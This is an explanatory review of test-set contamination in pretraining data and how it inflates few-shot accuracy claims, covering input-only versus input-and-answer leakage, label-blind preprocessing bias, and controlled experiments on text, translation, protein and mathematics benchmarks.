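# Whether few-shot accuracy claims hold when the pretraining data may contain the test set

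## Few-shot claims and the ways test data reach an unlabelled corpus

Few-shot learning is machine learning for tasks with only a handful of labelled examples. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "spam" for an email or "pangolin" for a photograph. Few-shot accuracy is the share of test items a model gets right after receiving only a few such examples, and researchers cite it as evidence that the model learns new tasks quickly. But the model's developers have already trained it on an enormous corpus of raw text or images, which may contain the test items, rewordings of them, or long practice at the task that the few examples supposedly introduce. The presence of some or all of the test data in the training data is called contamination.

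### Three ways to run a few-shot test

The early training is self-supervised pretraining, in which the model trains on raw data and the targets come from the data themselves. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Google's BERT fills in words that the training program has hidden, and an image model may have to reconstruct a missing patch. Because nobody has to annotate the data, the corpus can include a good part of the public web.

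With large language models, the few labelled examples usually go into the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 solved examples followed by one unsolved item, and did not change the model's weights. Smaller models are more often fine-tuned briefly on the labelled examples, which does change their weights. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, trained BERT and GPT-2 on 50 or 100 labelled texts per task before testing them.

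Image researchers favour the N-way k-shot episode, in which the model receives k labelled pictures from each of N classes (the support set) and must sort further pictures from the same classes (the query set). The tester averages accuracy over many episodes, each with a fresh draw. In a 5-way 1-shot episode, the model gets five labelled pictures, and guessing would score 20%. The test classes must not occur in the training data because, as *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) explains, only then does the test measure the learning of new concepts. That rule dates from when researchers chose the training classes by hand, whereas a web-sized corpus has no list of classes to check against.

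### What the score may show

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy after seeing eight labelled examples. The modest reading of this result is that the model will classify about 90% of new reviews from the same source correctly, which is what someone who wants to use it needs to know. This reading fails if the pretraining corpus contained the test reviews with their ratings, because part of the 90% then comes from the model recalling those ratings.

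One can also take the score to show that eight labels are enough. Even if the corpus contained none of the test items, this claim fails if it held thousands of other reviews with star attached ratings. The 90% would be real, but the eight labels would not have produced it. Li and Flanigan (2023) call this case task contamination, in their paper *Task Contamination*, and hold that it leaves an evaluation "no longer zero or few-shot".

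The strongest reading of a few-shot claim is that the model learned a class or task absent from its pretraining data. That reading is false if the data include other examples of the class or task, even if they include no test items. A model that trained on hundreds of uncaptioned pangolin photographs, none of them in the test set, did not learn what a pangolin looks like from the single picture in the support set.

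The same corpus can therefore undermine one claim but not another, and papers do not always make clear which claim they intend. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt or recognises one it learned in pretraining, and suggested that the answer varies by task. They thought the model might learn to unscramble words from the prompt, but must have learned to translate during pretraining.

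### Answers inside unlabelled text

"Unlabelled" is a misleading word for text. It means that no annotator added labels for the purpose of training. It does not mean that the answers are absent. Take a web page with the line "What is the capital of Australia? Canberra." A next-token model trains on every position in that line, and one term of its training loss is

$$-\log p(\text{Canberra} \mid \text{What is the capital of Australia?})$$

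which is exactly the quantity that supervised training on the question and its answer would reduce. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, made the argument in general form when they introduced GPT-2: the supervised objective is the next-word objective evaluated on only part of the sequence. They had examples to hand. Their corpus of some eight million web documents contained passages in which a writer quotes a French sentence and then gives the English, so a model that merely continued text was also training on translation pairs.

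Unlike a web page, a folder of photographs without captions cannot leak the answers to a classification test, because the model is trained to predict missing patches of pixels and the word "pangolin" never appears. The folder can still contain the test pictures or other pictures of the same animals. If captions or file names are included in training, the answers can leak too, as they can from a web page.

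Four kinds of contamination follow from this.

| Kind | What the corpus holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input-only | The test input without its answer | The review "Slow start, lovely ending", with no rating |
| Input-and-answer | The test input with its correct answer | The same review beside its five stars |
| Semantic duplicate | An item that shares no long string with the test item but whose solution suffices to solve it | The test requires a Python function that flattens a nested list; the corpus has one under another name, written another way |
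| Class overlap | Examples of a class that the test treats as new | Pangolin photographs, none of them in the test |

The nested list example is real. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found it in the training data of the open model Olmo 3. The test's solution works through the list with a stack, while the corpus version uses recursion, so a search for shared strings would match the two only by chance.

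Some researchers would not count every row of the table as contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, reserve the term for leaks that give some signal of the correct label. They class input-only exposure as transductive learning, a long-accepted practice in which a model trains on the test inputs but not the labels. Data that help a model cannot all count as contamination either, because, as *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) points out, any model that beats chance got its ability from somewhere in its corpus. Much of this dispute is about what to call contamination. An item's effect on the score needs its own definition, separate from its presence in the corpus.

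### Inflation as a counterfactual

Write $A(D)$ for a model's accuracy on a test set after training on corpus $D$, and $C$ for the part of $D$ that overlaps with the test. Then

$$\text{inflation} = A(D) - A(D \setminus C)$$

where both models have the same design and the same length of training, and receive the same few labelled examples. Whoever holds the finished model can measure the first term. The second belongs to a model that, as a rule, nobody trained.

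In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model. They trained the first on general instructions mixed with questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and repeated each leaked question three times. They trained the second on the same number of items, all of them general instructions. On the leaked questions, the contaminated model scored 0.976 and the clean one 0.287, an inflation of 69 percentage points. Someone who saw only the 0.976 could not tell that it was inflated. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and one with the answer key.

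Comparing items within a single model cannot replace the missing twin, because the items that occur in the corpus may be easier or harder than the rest. Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 items occur in the corpus, and the model gets 90% of those and 70% of the others right, or 74% overall. If the twin would also have scored 70% on the 200, inflation is 4 points. If the 200 are famous, easy questions on which the twin would have scored 90%, inflation is zero. If they are hard questions on which the twin would have scored 50%, inflation is 8 points. The model's observed scores are the same in all three cases. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) names difficulty, format and popularity among the ways exposed and unexposed items tend to differ.

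Singh's own remedy was to control which answers each model was exposed to. He wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options and a correct answer that depended on an arbitrary private fact, so a model could not work it out by skill. He then trained two variants of each model and gave each variant the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that every task had one exposed score and one unexposed score. Unexposed accuracy was about 25%, the level of chance, and exposure added between 3.22 and 10.66 points across two models and two programming languages. This design gives unusually strong causal evidence, but the tasks are unlike those in a real test, where an unexposed model can solve some items by itself. The gains also can't be used to correct scores elsewhere, because they varied even within one model. Gemma 4 31B gained 10.66 points on SQL and 4.26 on Python.

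Using $D \setminus C$ also requires choosing what replaces the removed text. If unrelated text replaces the test items, the difference between the model and its twin includes whatever any text on the subject would have taught. Dubey therefore compares pretraining on the test's own texts with pretraining on an equal number of other texts from the same task, which isolates the effect of the particular items. This comparison suits a claim about accuracy on new items. For the claim that a few labels are enough, $C$ must include all labelled examples of the task, and for the claim that a class such as the pangolin is new, it must include every example of that class. How much a score is inflated therefore depends on the claim, and a larger $C$ makes the twin harder to build. For most closed models, as *CleanScore* (2026) observes, nobody outside the laboratory can inspect the corpus, so outsiders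 do not know $C$.

### Routes into the corpus

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, distinguished two ways for a test to end up in a web crawl: someone uploads the test, or its builders took their material from the web. They searched for exact matches in C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens filtered from an April 2019 crawl, and found a good deal of the second kind but no uploaded test files with labels. In QNLI, a model decides whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the test sentences but only 1.8% of the questions, so the contamination was input-only and partial. In summarisation, the reference summary is itself the answer, and C4 contained 15.49% of the reference summaries in XSum, a set of news articles.

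Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in the data used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining. Olmo 3's developers had run a decontamination procedure, and outsiders could find the error because the developers had also published their data. The developers have since corrected it.

The documents a test was written from are harder to keep out of a corpus than copies of the test itself. Radford and colleagues removed all of Wikipedia from GPT-2's corpus because so many tests draw on it, but they found that the corpus still contained *The Jungle Book*, one of the books used for the test questions in the Children's Book Test. Keeping a test private does not keep its sources out of the corpus. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics test written from published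 case reports, which are in any ordinary web crawl even though the test never leaks.

In medicine and other fields with few data, separate collections often draw on the same archive. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of brain-tumour scans, takes into account that the same scan may appear, resized or re-encoded, in supposedly separate collections. It also counts it as a leak when two adjacent slices of one patient's tumour fall on opposite sides of the train-test split. A duplicate detector doesn't flag the slices because they are different files, but they contain nearly the same evidence.

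The newest route is synthetic data, text that one model writes and another trains on. Li and Flanigan searched the fine-tuning data of two early models trained this way. Alpaca's data came from an OpenAI model and contained eight examples of a standard sentiment test. Vicuna's came from ChatGPT and contained 33 examples of RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Both models beat LLaMA, the model they were built on, on those tasks. But the gains only loosely matched the contamination found, since Alpaca's largest gain, 24.2%, came on a task for which the search found no examples.

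*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest count of contamination, though it is now dated. It contains 566 entries collected from 23 contributors for a workshop on data contamination. It lists 432 cases of contamination, 317 of them involving test sets, and 144 findings of none (these add up to 576, a discrepancy the report does not explain). C4 had the most reported cases of any corpus (35), and GPT-3 had the most of any model (24). These are counts of volunteered reports and a poor guide to rates. Any overlap above zero counted as contamination, and GPT-3 leads partly because its developers searched their own corpus for test items and published what they found. A model whose developer publishes nothing can appear uncontaminated. GPT-3's entries include the word-scrambling tasks that Brown and colleagues had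 thought most likely to be new to the model, though a few matching strings would be enough for a task to be listed.

A more systematic search gives less cause for alarm. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked 82 datasets against four open corpora. Fifteen had at least 5% of their test items in one of the corpora, and one of these, the small reasoning test COPA, was entirely in RedPajama. The other 67 were largely or wholly absent. The search counted an item only when all its input fields appeared together in a single document, so it would have missed reworded copies.

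## Pretraining on test inputs without their labels

Much of the contamination that Dodge and colleagues found in C4 consisted of test inputs without their answers, and researchers disagree about whether such exposure inflates scores at all. In the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman warn that every step of building a model must leave out the test samples, except for early steps that ignore the labels. In their example, an analyst with 50 samples keeps the 1,000 predictors (measured quantities) that vary most across all 50, including the test samples. They write that because this filtering ignores the labels, it "does not give the predictors an unfair advantage".

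Some benchmark builders encourage pretraining on unlabelled test inputs. In *RAFT* (2021), Alex, Lifland and colleagues set practical text classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each and let entrants train on the unlabelled test texts. They reasoned that people who need a classifier usually have plenty of unlabelled text. In their experience, users of a classification tool who have a few thousand unlabelled examples will label about 50. Gururangan and colleagues took the opposite view in *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020). A rival system had outscored theirs on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and they objected that its developers had trained its word vectors (numerical representations of words, learned from raw text) on the test set.

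Dubey, who compared these positions, points out that the textbook passage gives no evidence. All three cases concern label-blind steps, which use no test labels but may use test inputs.

### How a bias arises without labels

Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, set out to refute the textbook's exception. They define the bias of an evaluation as

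$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\left[e_{\text{val}} - e_{\text{gen}}\right]$$

where $e_{\text{val}}$ is the model's average error on the held-out items (they call these the validation set), $e_{\text{gen}}$ is the same model's expected error on new items from the same source, and the expectation runs over random draws of the data. Both terms are errors, so a negative bias flatters the model.

If the validation items played no part in building the model, they are just like new items and the validation score is unbiased. But suppose the analyst first fits a transformation of the inputs, such as a rescaling or a choice of predictors, to the training and validation inputs together. The validation inputs then influence the transformation and new inputs do not, so the two no longer have the same distribution after they are transformed, even if the analyst used no labels.

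One of their examples is simple enough to work by hand. Say a model must predict the price of a bottle of wine from its vineyard. There are 20 equally common vineyards, and all bottles from the same vineyard have the same price. Prices are measured from the overall average and have a variance of 1. The analyst has 20 training bottles and one validation bottle. Before training, she counts the vineyards across all 21 bottles and merges any that appear fewer than two times into a single "rare" category. The model predicts the average price, zero, for rare vineyards. For any other vineyard, it predicts the mean price of the training bottles from there, which is exactly right. The model therefore errs only on rare vineyards, where its squared error averages 1, so its mean squared error equals the probability that a bottle's vineyard is rare.

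The validation bottle itself counts towards the cutoff of two. Its vineyard is rare only if none of the 20 training bottles came from there:

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{20} \approx 0.358$$

A new bottle did not take part in the count. Its vineyard is rare if it appeared zero times or once among the 21:

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{21} + \tfrac{21}{20}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{20} \approx 0.717$$

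The measured error is therefore half the true error. The whole gap comes from vineyards with exactly one training bottle. If the validation bottle comes from such a vineyard, it raises the count to two, so the vineyard isn't merged and the model can use the training bottle's price. If a new bottle comes from one, the analyst has usually already merged the vineyard and discarded that price. The analyst used only the bottles' vineyards, not their prices, to decide what to merge.

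The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. When Moscovich and Rosset simulated the merging of rare categories with a cutoff of four, the sign of the bias depended on the amount of noise and the size of the validation set. They also simulated the kind of example the textbook uses, choosing the predictors with the highest variance before fitting a linear regression, and the measured error was too high in every case. A predictor is more likely to be chosen when a validation sample has an extreme value for it, and extreme values tend to produce large errors. In one setting, with 20 to 25 training samples, the measured error was so high that an analyst would have rejected the model in favour of always predicting zero, although the model was better.

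In all these examples, the bias approaches zero as the number of training samples grows, if everything else stays fixed. With 200 training bottles instead of 20, the gap in the wine example falls below 0.001. But this doesn't always happen. Moscovich and Rosset construct an artificial transformation that leaves every input in the dataset unchanged and maps all other inputs to a single point. A regression on the transformed data can have a measured error of zero and a true error of 1, however large the dataset. In the variance example, the bias grows without limit if the number of candidate predictors grows while the number of samples stays fixed.

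Few-shot learning has few labelled samples and models with at least millions of adjustable weights, so it is closer to the conditions where the bias was large. But the sign and size of the bias depend on the whole procedure, and pretraining a language model is very different from filtering predictors, so the bias from pretraining had to be measured directly.

### A paired experiment on text classifiers

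Dubey did so on 25 English classification tasks, among them news topics, spam and hate speech. For each task, Dubey drew three separate samples: a set of labelled texts for training, a set of test texts, and an equally large set of extra texts without labels. Three versions of the same model then took the same test:

- The base version trained on the labelled texts only.
- The extra version first continued its pretraining on the extra texts, and then trained on the labelled ones.
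- The test version first continued its pretraining on the test texts without their labels, and then trained on the labelled ones.

The extra version was never trained on the test texts, so its accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new texts. The test version was pretrained on the test texts without their labels, as RAFT encourages. The difference in accuracy between these two versions is the bias from using test texts, the quantity of interest. The difference between the extra and base versions is a control, because if further pretraining had no effect on the model, it would be unsurprising that the choice of texts had none either.

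Dubey varied the number of labelled texts (50 or 100) and unlabelled texts (50, 100, 200 or 500), and repeated each draw 20 to 100 times. In total, Dubey fine-tuned 81,000 copies of BERT and the smallest GPT-2. The table shows the range of average differences across the four amounts of unlabelled text, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | Labelled texts | Gain from independent extra text | Further change when the text is the test text |
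|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50 | 3.5 to 4.1 | −0.39 to +0.48 |
| BERT | 100 | 4.1 to 6.2 | −0.37 to +0.33 |
| GPT-2 | 50 | 3.8 to 4.6 | −0.08 to +0.18 |
| GPT-2 | 100 | 2.2 to 6.3 | −0.21 to +0.03 |

Pretraining on extra text from the task clearly helped, and it made almost no difference whether that text came from the test set. Positive bias on some of the 25 tasks could cancel out negative bias on others in the average, so Dubey also looked at each task separately. Twelve tasks had a positive average bias and thirteen a negative one, all smaller than one point, and no task showed a statistically significant positive bias in any setting. A few tasks showed a bias of three points or more in some setting with BERT, whose training varied more from run to run, but this bias did not recur consistently in the other settings.

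To check whether the models had trained on the test texts for long enough, Dubey gave GPT-2 two passes over the unlabelled texts instead of one. Its pretraining loss on those texts fell by a further 20% on average, but it classified less accurately than it did without the extra pretraining. Accuracy dropped by the same amount whether the texts came from the test set or were independent of it.

A third model, Mistral 7B, was trained on prompts that contained the texts, the instructions and the list of possible classes, and then classified the test texts zero-shot, without any labelled examples. Training on these prompts raised its accuracy, but prompts with test texts raised it no more than prompts with independent texts. This result is weaker evidence because Mistral's original corpus may already have contained the datasets, with or without labels, which would shrink both the gain from extra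 training and any difference between test and independent texts.

These results probably arise because a few hundred texts teach the model the vocabulary and style of the task, and independent texts teach those just as well. A single test text does leave a trace in the model. On the news task, a contamination test by Oren and colleagues flagged the model that had trained on test texts, even though its accuracy showed no measurable inflation. But the trace doesn't seem to help the model choose the label. Nothing here is as abrupt as in the wine example, where one validation bottle changed how the model treated a whole vineyard.

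The repeated draws were essential because running the experiment once per task can't reliably show whether the practice is fair. Dubey redid the analysis 500 times with only one random draw per task, which is often all that a benchmark provides. With 100 labelled and 500 unlabelled texts, the analysis indicated a significant bias, in one direction or the other, 47% of the time, and 50% of the time for the Mistral experiment. Few-shot scores in general have the same problem because they depend heavily on which examples the model receives. Dubey therefore recommends that benchmarks supply several independent training sets.

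Dubey's experiments added a short round of pretraining to models that had already been pretrained. They did not include test texts in a model's initial pretraining, where a web crawl would put them. They also did not cover semi-supervised methods, in which a model predicts labels for the test texts and is then trained on those predictions, or researchers who adjust their method after reading the test texts. All the tasks involve sorting single English texts into at most 25 classes.

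### How much the answers contribute

Two groups put test data into the main pretraining run, and both compared inputs alone with inputs plus answers. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They left one corpus unchanged, added the input texts of four tests to another, and added the same texts, followed by the evaluation prompt and the correct answer, to a third. They trained each model three times, from different random starting points.

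| Test and measure | Original corpus | With input texts | With texts, prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, reading comprehension (F1) | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| CNN and Daily Mail, summarisation (ROUGE-1) | 24.76 | 26.84 | 28.80 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions (accuracy, %) | 22.87 | 23.03 | 23.13 |
| SST-2, sentiment (accuracy, %) | 48.34 | 54.89 | 51.02 |

F1 and ROUGE-1 measure how many words the model's output shares with the reference answer. Pretraining on the texts alone gave less than a third of the gain from texts with answers on SQuAD, and about half on summarisation. On SST-2, however, the texts alone raised accuracy by more than six points, and adding the answers gave a smaller gain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that classification depends mostly on understanding the input, and that the added prompts may have acted as noise. A simpler reading is that none of these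 models could do the task. About 56% of the SST-2 items are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three. The MMLU scores are also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The gains from input texts on SQuAD and summarisation don't contradict Dubey. The experiment had no model trained on an equal amount of other news articles or encyclopaedia passages, so the gains may come from more training on that kind of text. The input in both tests also contains much of the answer, because a summary reuses words from its article and a SQuAD answer is a phrase from the passage. The gap between the last two columns is not purely the effect of the answers, because the added material also taught the model the format of the evaluation prompt.

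Translation separates inputs from answers more cleanly, because the source sentence is the input, the target sentence is the answer, and a corpus can contain one without the other. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) used models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 325 billion tokens. They first searched the corpus for the test sentences and dropped the roughly 10% of test examples it already contained. They then trained a clean model and continued training copies of it from saved checkpoints, with some test data mixed in. Some copies were given only the source sentences of WMT'23, the 2023 test from an annual translation competition, others only the target sentences, and others both together as a formatted pair.

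Pretraining on source sentences paired with their target translations raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. The smaller model's score rose by at most about 9 points. Source sentences alone and target sentences alone had smaller effects that varied by language, and repeating them made less difference than repeating pairs.

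Test sentences are also good training material, so some of these gains might reflect better translation. Kocyigit and colleagues therefore tested the same models on WMT'24, the following year's test, which none of them had seen. A model that had become better at translation should have gained on both tests. Models trained on only the sources or only the targets gained about as much on WMT'24 as on the contaminated test. For models trained on source-target pairs, the average gain was up to 26 BLEU points larger on the contaminated test than on WMT'24.

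This partly fills the gap that Dubey left, because here the model saw the test inputs during its main pretraining and at a much larger scale. The target sentences alone had surprisingly little effect. They are the correct answers, word for word, but the model could not use them without the matching input sentences. The inflation in the score came from seeing each input together with its answer.

### Protein models, where the corpus has no answers

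Proteins are a cleaner case than text, where it is hard to be sure that a corpus has no answers in it. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, and a protein language model trains by predicting hidden letters in a very large number of these strings. Researchers then train it briefly on a property that has to be measured in a laboratory, such as the temperature at which the protein loses its shape. The string does not include that temperature. *Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Calef, Liang et al., 2025) describes ignoring overlap between the pretraining sequences and the test proteins as standard practice, presumably because the sequences are so far removed from the labels.

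The evidence for proteins is less reassuring than for text. An early comparison in *UDSMProt* (2020) used position-specific scoring matrices, which record how often each amino acid occurs at each position among related proteins and can be computed without labels. Classifiers always scored slightly higher when the matrices were computed from a whole protein database, including the test proteins, than when they were computed from the training proteins alone.

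Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining*, found a larger effect for melting points. They compared a common way of splitting the data, which ignores what the language model saw in pretraining, with a split that keeps the test proteins dissimilar to the pretraining data. Ignoring the pretraining data distorted measured performance by 11.1% on average. However, the two splits have different test proteins, and some of the 11.1% could be a difference in difficulty, because proteins unlike anything in a large database may be harder to predict.

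*Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* (2026) removes that doubt by changing only how much the pretraining data overlapped with the test proteins, while keeping the model design, computing budget and task training fixed. The training, validation and test sets had no detectable homology (similarity that indicates common ancestry) between them, and were used both for pretraining and for the later task of finding and labeling domains, the recurring units from which proteins are built. More overlap substantially raised the model's sensitivity on the test set, meaning the share of true domains it found, but hardly changed its performance on the validation proteins. Pretraining on the test proteins therefore inflated the test result even without their labels.

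Test inputs helped here and not in Dubey's experiment, probably because the two experiments measured different things. Dubey's extra texts came from the same pool as the test texts, so the comparison model could learn from the test's close neighbours, and the experiment could measure only the added advantage of having seen the exact items. In the protein experiment, the model without overlap had trained on neither the test proteins nor any detectable relative of them, so its disadvantage was unfamiliarity with whole families. The gap might well have been much smaller if that model had trained on other members of those families, but none of these studies tested this.

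So a score from a model with overlap may be about right for new proteins from families that the corpus covers, but too high for proteins from other families. Biologists often care about those other families, and few-shot claims about unfamiliar classes also concern cases that the corpus does not cover.

Calef and colleagues checked for leakage from labelled training data, which is a separate question from the effect of pretraining on unlabelled test inputs. They gave pretrained protein models extra training to recognise substructures such as active sites, the parts of an enzyme where reactions take place. None of their outside tests used these labels, but active sites are informative about what an enzyme does, so overlap between the training and test proteins might have leaked the answers indirectly. They therefore repeated the extra training on filtered data. One version left out proteins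 that appeared in any test set, along with their clusters of similar proteins. A stricter version left out every protein with more than 30% sequence similarity to a test protein, which removed 131,440 of 423,885 training proteins.

Most scores barely changed, and the score for predicting enzyme class rose from 0.761 to 0.777 under the stricter filter. But the score for classifying the residues (single amino acids) that bind other molecules, which the extra training had raised from 0.367 to 0.411, was only 0.375 after strict filtering. The drop may be due to the smaller training set, so it doesn't prove leakage, but it makes the overall conclusion of no leakage slightly less certain. The filter applied only to the substructure training. The original self-supervised pretraining was unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show what the overlap there contributed.

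### What a label-blind step guarantees

Pretraining on test inputs without their labels cannot teach a model the test answers to recall later, provided the inputs themselves don't contain those answers. This condition was met in Dubey's 25 tidy datasets but may not be met in a web crawl. For text, the evidence from Dubey and from Kocyigit and colleagues suggests that leaving out the labels removes most of the risk to the modest few-shot claim, which is about accuracy on new items from the same source.

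How much any remaining bias matters also depends on what the user will do with the model. RAFT's rule makes sense for someone with a fixed set of 3,000 documents to sort, who can pretrain on all of them, label 50 and classify the rest. The benchmark measures exactly this procedure. In the wine example, 0.358 is the correct error for the bottle that was already in the cellar when the analyst counted the vineyards, and 0.717 is the correct error for the next delivery. The textbook's exception becomes misleading when someone reports 0.358 as the expected error for the next delivery.

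Pretraining on a benchmark's test texts can make a comparison between two models unfair even when the labels are left out. Dubey describes a model A that never trained on the unlabelled texts and a model B that did. B may score higher because it has adapted to the style and subject matter of that one benchmark, with no advantage on other work. In Dubey's own control, pretraining on a task's texts added between 2 and 6 points, whether or not they were the test texts, which suggests how large the effect can be. A gain of that size could move B past several better models on the RAFT leaderboard, where neighbouring entries differ by an average odds ratio of 1.03 (the odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), or about 0.6 of a point at 70% accuracy.

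Some few-shot methods can use unlabelled text, while others, such as putting examples in a prompt, usually use only the labelled examples. A ranking that includes both kinds partly measures which methods had access to the extra text. Any accuracy gained from that text is also not evidence that a small number of labels, such as 50, is enough.

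## Pretraining on test items together with their answers

Including a test question and its answer in the pretraining corpus raises the score only if the model trains on the pair often enough to store the answer, retains it through later training, and produces it in response to the test prompt. Kocyigit and colleagues found large gains in translation, while other experiments have found anything from no inflation to nearly perfect scores. Much depends on how many times an item occurs in the training data and how much other text the model trains on.

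### Memorising an answer and exploiting it

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, ran an early controlled experiment. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled examples from a classification task, such as SST-5, in which a model rates the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale. The mix included the task's training set and half of its test items, chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the model on the same training set, tested it on both halves, and defined two measures:

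$$\text{mem} = L_{\text{seen}} - L_{\text{unseen}} \qquad\qquad \text{expl} = T_{\text{seen}} - T_{\text{unseen}}$$

Here $L$ is the pretrained model's accuracy at filling in a hidden label after the text, before any fine-tuning, and $T$ is its accuracy on the task after fine-tuning. The first measures memorisation, and the second measures exploitation. Because the items the model saw were chosen at random, exploitation is also an estimate of inflation.

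With 200 copies of the SST-5 data in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than one. The model could still fill in some of the labels, but it classified the seen sentences about as well as the unseen ones. This may be because a fine-tuned BERT normally answers through a newly trained classification layer instead of filling in a blank, so the memorised labels had little effect.

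A prompted language model has no such extra layer. It answers by predicting the next token, which is also how it stored the label, so memorisation should lead to exploitation more readily. Magar and Schwartz suspected this of prompt-based few-shot methods but did not test them. The contamination levels they tested also do not apply to these models, because BERT hides only about 15% of the tokens in its training text and usually does not have to predict a given label, whereas a next-token model trains on every one.

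### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied a test that requires models to write out solutions. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best performance for a fixed amount of computation (the "Chinchilla" ratio, after the model used to establish it). At test time, the model always wrote the most probable next token, and a program checked the final answer.

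Accuracy stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies and was at its maximum from about 100 onwards. For the largest model, 100 copies are about 2% of the training tokens. The gain came entirely from recitation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, accuracy was at most 0.04% for every number of copies they reported. But models this small cannot solve competition problems anyway, so larger models might still apply what they memorise to reworded items.

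The loss on the test set, which measures how improbable the model finds the reference solutions, responded at much lower doses. For each dose, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the models' losses:

$$L(C) = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation spent on pretraining and $E$ is a floor that no amount of computation would get below. For the clean corpus the fitted floor was 3.594. Almost every model trained with even one copy of the test set had a lower loss than that. Taken at face value, a single copy did more for the loss than unlimited training on clean data, while accuracy hardly moved.

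These findings are consistent because the loss is an average over tokens, while each answer is marked either right or wrong. If contamination raises the probability of the correct next token from 3% to 10%, the loss on that token falls from 3.5 to 2.3. But if another token has a probability of 20%, the model still writes that one, and one wrong token can ruin a solution hundreds of tokens long. The loss therefore starts to fall with the first copy, but accuracy rises only when the correct token is the model's first choice almost everywhere. This means that a low score is poor evidence of a clean corpus, and a suspiciously low loss does not establish that the score is inflated.

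I would not lean on the floor itself, which comes from a handful of small models with one training run each.

The single copy also added 1.4 million tokens of competition mathematics, so part of the drop in loss may come from familiarity with the style of the solutions rather than memory of particular ones.

Whether a model reproduces a stored solution also depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly it picks tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Accuracy held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. At 1, the accuracy of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of up to 40, to the level of clean models, while models trained on 10 copies or fewer lost only about half of their already low accuracy.

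A recited solution has to survive every draw. The probability of drawing the whole of it is

$$P = \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t\right)$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $T$ is the length of the solution. With a loss of 0.01 on every token, the model completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In the largest model with 316 copies, going from temperature 0 to 1 cost about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and practically all of it at 400 tokens. Only at the highest doses did the loss shrink so quickly along the solution that the sum levelled off, and then the model could recite at almost any length.

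Schaeffer and colleagues call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" for contamination. This label seems premature, since none of their models had any real mathematical ability, and a capable uncontaminated model may also lose accuracy at high temperature.

### The same training with and without planted items

For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without planted test items, a comparison that is usually unavailable. Their main models come in pairs, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and 100 billion or 500 billion training tokens. Both models in a pair trained on the same web corpus in nearly the same order, but for one of them the researchers inserted extra texts between the documents. These included items from MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), PIQA (everyday physical tasks), PopQA (factual questions) and WinoGrande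 (working out what a pronoun refers to). The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so items repeated more often are not systematically easier or harder than the others. The inserted texts made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. This threshold is far lower than on MATH, probably because PopQA's answers are short and the other two tests are multiple-choice. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the model only has to assign the right option a higher probability than the others, so a small change in loss can change its answer when the options are close.

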